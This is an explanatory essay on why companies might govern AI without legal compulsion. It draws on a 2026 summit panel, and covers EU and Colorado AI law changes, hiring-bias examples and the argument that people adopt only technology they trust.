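The IAPP accepts that a committee might be irrelevant to a smaller company, and expects such companies to hire senior generalists instead. Smaller companies need a committee less because its main purpose is to connect departments, and in a firm of 15 people the office manager may already handle privacy, contracts and suppliers. But the firm lacks knowledge, and its generalist would have to be something like the "unicorn" that Hughes says nobody will find.

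Participants in the discussion called for accessible guidance, testing frameworks and support, which would spare each small firm from working everything out alone. A small firm can also keep the most useful part of the larger structure at almost no cost. If the office manager wants to buy an AI tool, a director can review the purchase, with the power to refuse it, and they can pay for an outside specialist when the tool will make decisions about people.

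## Why should a company govern AI when no law requires it?

Hughes gave two reasons on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in India, where he moderated a panel of two regulators, a Microsoft executive and a civil liberties campaigner. The transcript appears in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). He began with how the summit's name had changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England to the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and now the AI Impact Summit. "There clearly is a deregulatory mood in the air," he said. The EU was already loosening its AI Act, and he had heard little discussion of new laws.

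Hughes noticed that about half the banners and posters on the exhibition floor mentioned trust, safety or privacy. He wondered whether people had really turned against guardrails or had "just gotten quiet" about needing them. He said companies should govern AI even when no law requires it because, for businesses, "risk exists regardless of whether there's a law in place or not", and because people won't use a technology they don't trust.

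### Risk without a law

Hughes first made the case in 2023, when he advised companies to adopt ethical principles while they waited for legislation. "We do not have laws in place yet," he told InformationWeek, and he expected the EU to finish its AI Act that autumn. A company could follow that advice just to get ahead of the law. By 2026 lawmakers were postponing and cutting their rules, so he needed a reason that would apply even if no law came.

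The harms he named on the panel ranged from children's safety and intellectual property to algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Several of these, like the defamation he had worried about in 2023, are legal risks under laws much older than AI. A company whose chatbot libels somebody can be sued even in a country with no AI law. So "no law" in his argument usually means "no AI law", and the argument is strong when read that way. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said business customers already think this way because they expect to be the ones sued if an AI product goes wrong.

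A company can also get into trouble without clearly breaking a rule. John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, said that in January his office contacted Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and privacy regulators abroad about Grok, an AI chatbot that makes images. He thought regulators who agreed on what they expected could have a powerful effect, whether or not anyone could point to a regulation the platform had breached. He had also found that TikTok doesn't work in India, and took it as a reminder that countries can switch a service off.

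But self-interest gives a company reason to address only the risks to itself. Suppose its hiring software marks down older applicants. The company loses some good candidates, probably without noticing, and the applicants lose jobs. Unless one of them can prove what happened, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the argument that "risk exists" gives the company little reason to spend money on prevention.

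Amanda Craig, Microsoft's general manager for responsible AI policy, said the company singles out uses of AI that could affect someone's life opportunities, cause psychological or physical harm, or affect human rights. Any company could adopt these categories voluntarily, but because they concern harm to other people, it would need a better motive than protecting itself.

### What the law requires in late 2026

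The EU and Colorado have both retreated on AI regulation since the panel met. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July. It postpones the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and lending. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI, the maker of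 Grok, could delay it.

The two laws require only some of the measures in Hughes's approach:

| Measure | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | No general duty | No general duty |
| AI impact assessment | From 2 December 2027, for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | No duty, because the 2026 law dropped it |
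| Accountability structure | For providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No general duty, but a person can request human review of an adverse decision |
| Cross-functional committee | No duty | No duty |

The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, and "deployer" for the company that uses it. *Article 17*, as shown on the European Commission's website, requires a provider to write down what its managers and other staff are responsible for, from testing the system to reporting serious incidents. Smaller providers can do this on a smaller scale.

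Deployers must carry out the assessment before they first use the system, according to the pre-omnibus wording of the European Commission's *Article 27*. They must describe who could be affected, the specific harms, the human oversight, and what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authorities. If a data protection impact assessment already covers part of this, the new assessment complements it, so Hughes's advice to build on privacy work fits the Act well.

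Companies could do all this and still miss many systems, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The imaginary bank that bought its loan-ranking tool in October 2026 would not have to do an assessment under the AI Act even in 2028 if the vendor left the design unchanged, though it would still have to do one under the GDPR. This example is the strongest support for Hughes's first reason, because the tool would be just as likely to rank younger applicants unfairly low before the deadline as after it.

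One of the Act's duties applies to nearly everybody. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to make sure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The omnibus softened this duty, so companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. According to the regulation, the stricter version burdened companies, especially small ones, but literacy should be a priority whether or not the law demands it. Hughes would presumably agree, since he makes the same argument about governance and his association sells training in AI literacy.

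The omnibus also makes it easier for the bank to collect data on ethnicity to test its tool for bias. The regulation doesn't require deployers to run such a test, but it now lets them use this kind of data when no other data would work, provided that they secure it, don't share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### Cookie banners

Hughes, who has worked in privacy since the mid-1990s, told the panel that people have been arguing since at least the late 1990s about how to regulate cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor. Companies find cookie consent banners painful to build, and he was "not entirely sure" that the banners achieve what anyone hoped for. He offered this as a warning about writing rules for harms before a technology is in wide use.

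The example also shows why he separates governance from compliance. A website can display a lawful banner that every visitor clicks but that protects hardly anyone. A company that asks only what the law requires will add the banner and do nothing more to protect visitors.

Givens drew a different lesson, that lawmakers had understood the harm but chosen the wrong remedy, because they left the work to users, who lack the time to read disclosures and have little choice of service. Hughes had made a similar point a few minutes earlier, when he said that consent moves much of the burden onto the individual. Edwards preferred to talk about "agency", by which he meant control that lasts after the first click, such as a button that deletes everything.

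Colorado's new law requires a company to tell people when they interact with a system that materially influences such a decision, but many will probably ignore the notice as they ignore cookie banners. After an adverse decision, the company must also explain in plain language within 30 days what part the system played, and the person can correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider.

Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the change to Colorado's AI law as a move from broad governance to transparency, notice, records and human review. EPIC (2026), a privacy campaign group, objected that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before suing.

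### The applicant who never hears back

Edwards didn't think the lack of a British AI law left a gap, at least for the AI applications now available. UK data protection law applies wherever technology touches personal data, and it already requires impact assessments and privacy by design. Businesses want to show customers that they deserve trust, he said, "but by what metric?" The law gives them a common one, and his office explains how the law applies to new activities such as training a model. A British company that uses AI on personal data must therefore already do much of what Hughes recommends.

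Givens replied that a law can apply and still fail to help the people it is meant to protect. American law forbids employers to discriminate by age. If a prejudiced manager throws out older people's applications, a victim has some chance of proving it. But an applicant rejected by software hears nothing and has no way to know why. Even an applicant who sued would struggle to prove the case. So she wants the law to require disclosure about systems used in high-risk decisions, along with impact assessments to check for discrimination.

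Her argument is more convincing in the case of hiring. A British employer's assessment might find the bias, but the law doesn't generally require the employer to publish the assessment, so the applicant still wouldn't know. Edwards's office can demand to see it, which helps if someone gives the office a reason to look.

Colorado shows why Givens asked for two things. From January, a rejected applicant there can learn that software ranked her low and ask for a human review. She can't tell from her own case whether the software marks down older people in general. That requires comparing many applicants, and Colorado has dropped the duty to do so. In February, Hughes said that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, had not "taken off around the world", and Givens cited Colorado as evidence that other places were adopting ideas like the EU's. Three months later, Hughes's position looked stronger.

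Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner at Singapore's data protection authority, offered a rule for when to legislate. Singapore passes laws against clear harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates, and uses existing laws, guidelines and codes of practice for the rest, partly because it can update a code faster than a statute. Hughes applied her rule to Givens's example, calling it a clear harm and saying it "may be a place where additional regulatory structure might be helpful". He was cautious, as one would expect from the head of a policy-neutral association, but he conceded that voluntary governance isn't always enough.

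Hughes's first reason is least likely to be enough where a harm is hidden. An employer that tests its hiring software and finds age bias has created a document that a court might one day read, while a competitor that never tests has none. The careful employer may therefore take on more legal risk than the careless one, at least until it fixes the software. Requiring both to test would remove most of that disadvantage. Hughes's first reason is much stronger for risks that would harm the company itself, such as a leak of its own secrets.

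### President Harrison's light switches

Hughes illustrated his second reason with a story. When the White House got electricity in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife Caroline were terrified of the switches, so they hired Ike Hoover, the Edison Company's electrician, to work them. "We won't use it if we don't trust it," Hughes concluded. He returned to the theme in a May talk, which V2 Security's *A Call to Action* (2026) advertised as covering trust and the history of innovation.

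The story is probably true. The White House Historical Association's *Irwin H. Hoover* also reports that Harrison, afraid of the new technology, hired Hoover to turn the lights on and off each day. The original source is Hoover's memoir, which says the family avoided the switches "for fear of getting a shock" (quoted in Chavez, 2026, *The U.S. President Who Was Afraid of Touching Light Switches*).

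The memoir came out in 1934, after Hoover's death, and some of his colleagues and several historians have questioned whether he wrote it. Schwartz, in *The Mystery of Irwin Hood Hoover's Forty-Two Years in the White House*, adds that eyewitnesses often disagreed with it and that Hoover described events he hadn't seen. However, Schwartz's examples come from the 1920s and 1930s, and Hoover turned the switches himself in 1891.

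The problem with the moral is that the Harrisons did use electric light. Hoover turned on the lamps in the halls and parlours every evening and left them on until he came back in the morning. An article by the White House Historical Association quotes the memoir's description of the family as "much interested" in the new device. It also describes a reception that September where the staff darkened the East Room, then switched on the lights to impress a party of doctors. After his presidency, Harrison had electricity installed in his house in Indianapolis, according to the National Park Service's *Benjamin Harrison Home*.

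The Harrisons used a technology they feared by employing somebody who understood it. That fits Hughes's older argument, that organisations need trained people, better than his argument about trust. Hoover spared the family from touching the switches, but turning them himself didn't make the wiring safer. A company can likewise hire a reassuring AI governance officer, or print "trust" on a banner, without improving its AI, a risk Hughes didn't mention.

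### Do people use only what they trust?

The panel agreed that adoption depends on trust. Craig said Microsoft had seen this through several generations of technology, and Givens called trust "the fuel of innovation", but neither gave figures. At the IAPP's own summit a few weeks later, Prince Harry said people's trust in technology companies "has been broken". MLex reporters Madeline Hughes, Maria Dinzeo and colleagues (2026), in *IAPP Global Summit puts focus on technology's human cost*, connect his speech to two jury verdicts from the week before, which found Meta and YouTube liable for design features that harmed children. People still use both companies' services in enormous numbers, perhaps because their friends are there or because they have no better alternative, and neither reason requires trust.

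This rules out the strict version of Hughes's claim, but a milder version could still be true. More trust might lead people to use AI for more valuable things, even if the number of users stayed the same. For example, someone may ask a chatbot she distrusts for a recipe but refuse to show it her medical records. To test the milder version, a researcher would need to know what people use AI for, as well as whether they use it.

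Even the milder version helps the case for voluntary governance only if customers can tell a well-governed product from a badly governed one. Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, told the same summit that AI companies have a commercial incentive to protect privacy and compete on techniques they can demonstrate, but customers usually can't check such techniques themselves.

Givens compared AI to cars. People drive without understanding engines because product liability and other laws spare them some of the checking. Edwards made a similar point about common standards. Both agreed with Hughes that trust matters and used that as an argument for regulation.

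Business customers are in the best position to prove Hughes right. A bank can ask a vendor where the loan data used to train its model came from, and buy elsewhere if it gets no answer. If enough banks do that, vendors have a reason to test their models even when no law requires it. Job applicants don't have this power, because the employer picks the software and applicants may never learn its name.
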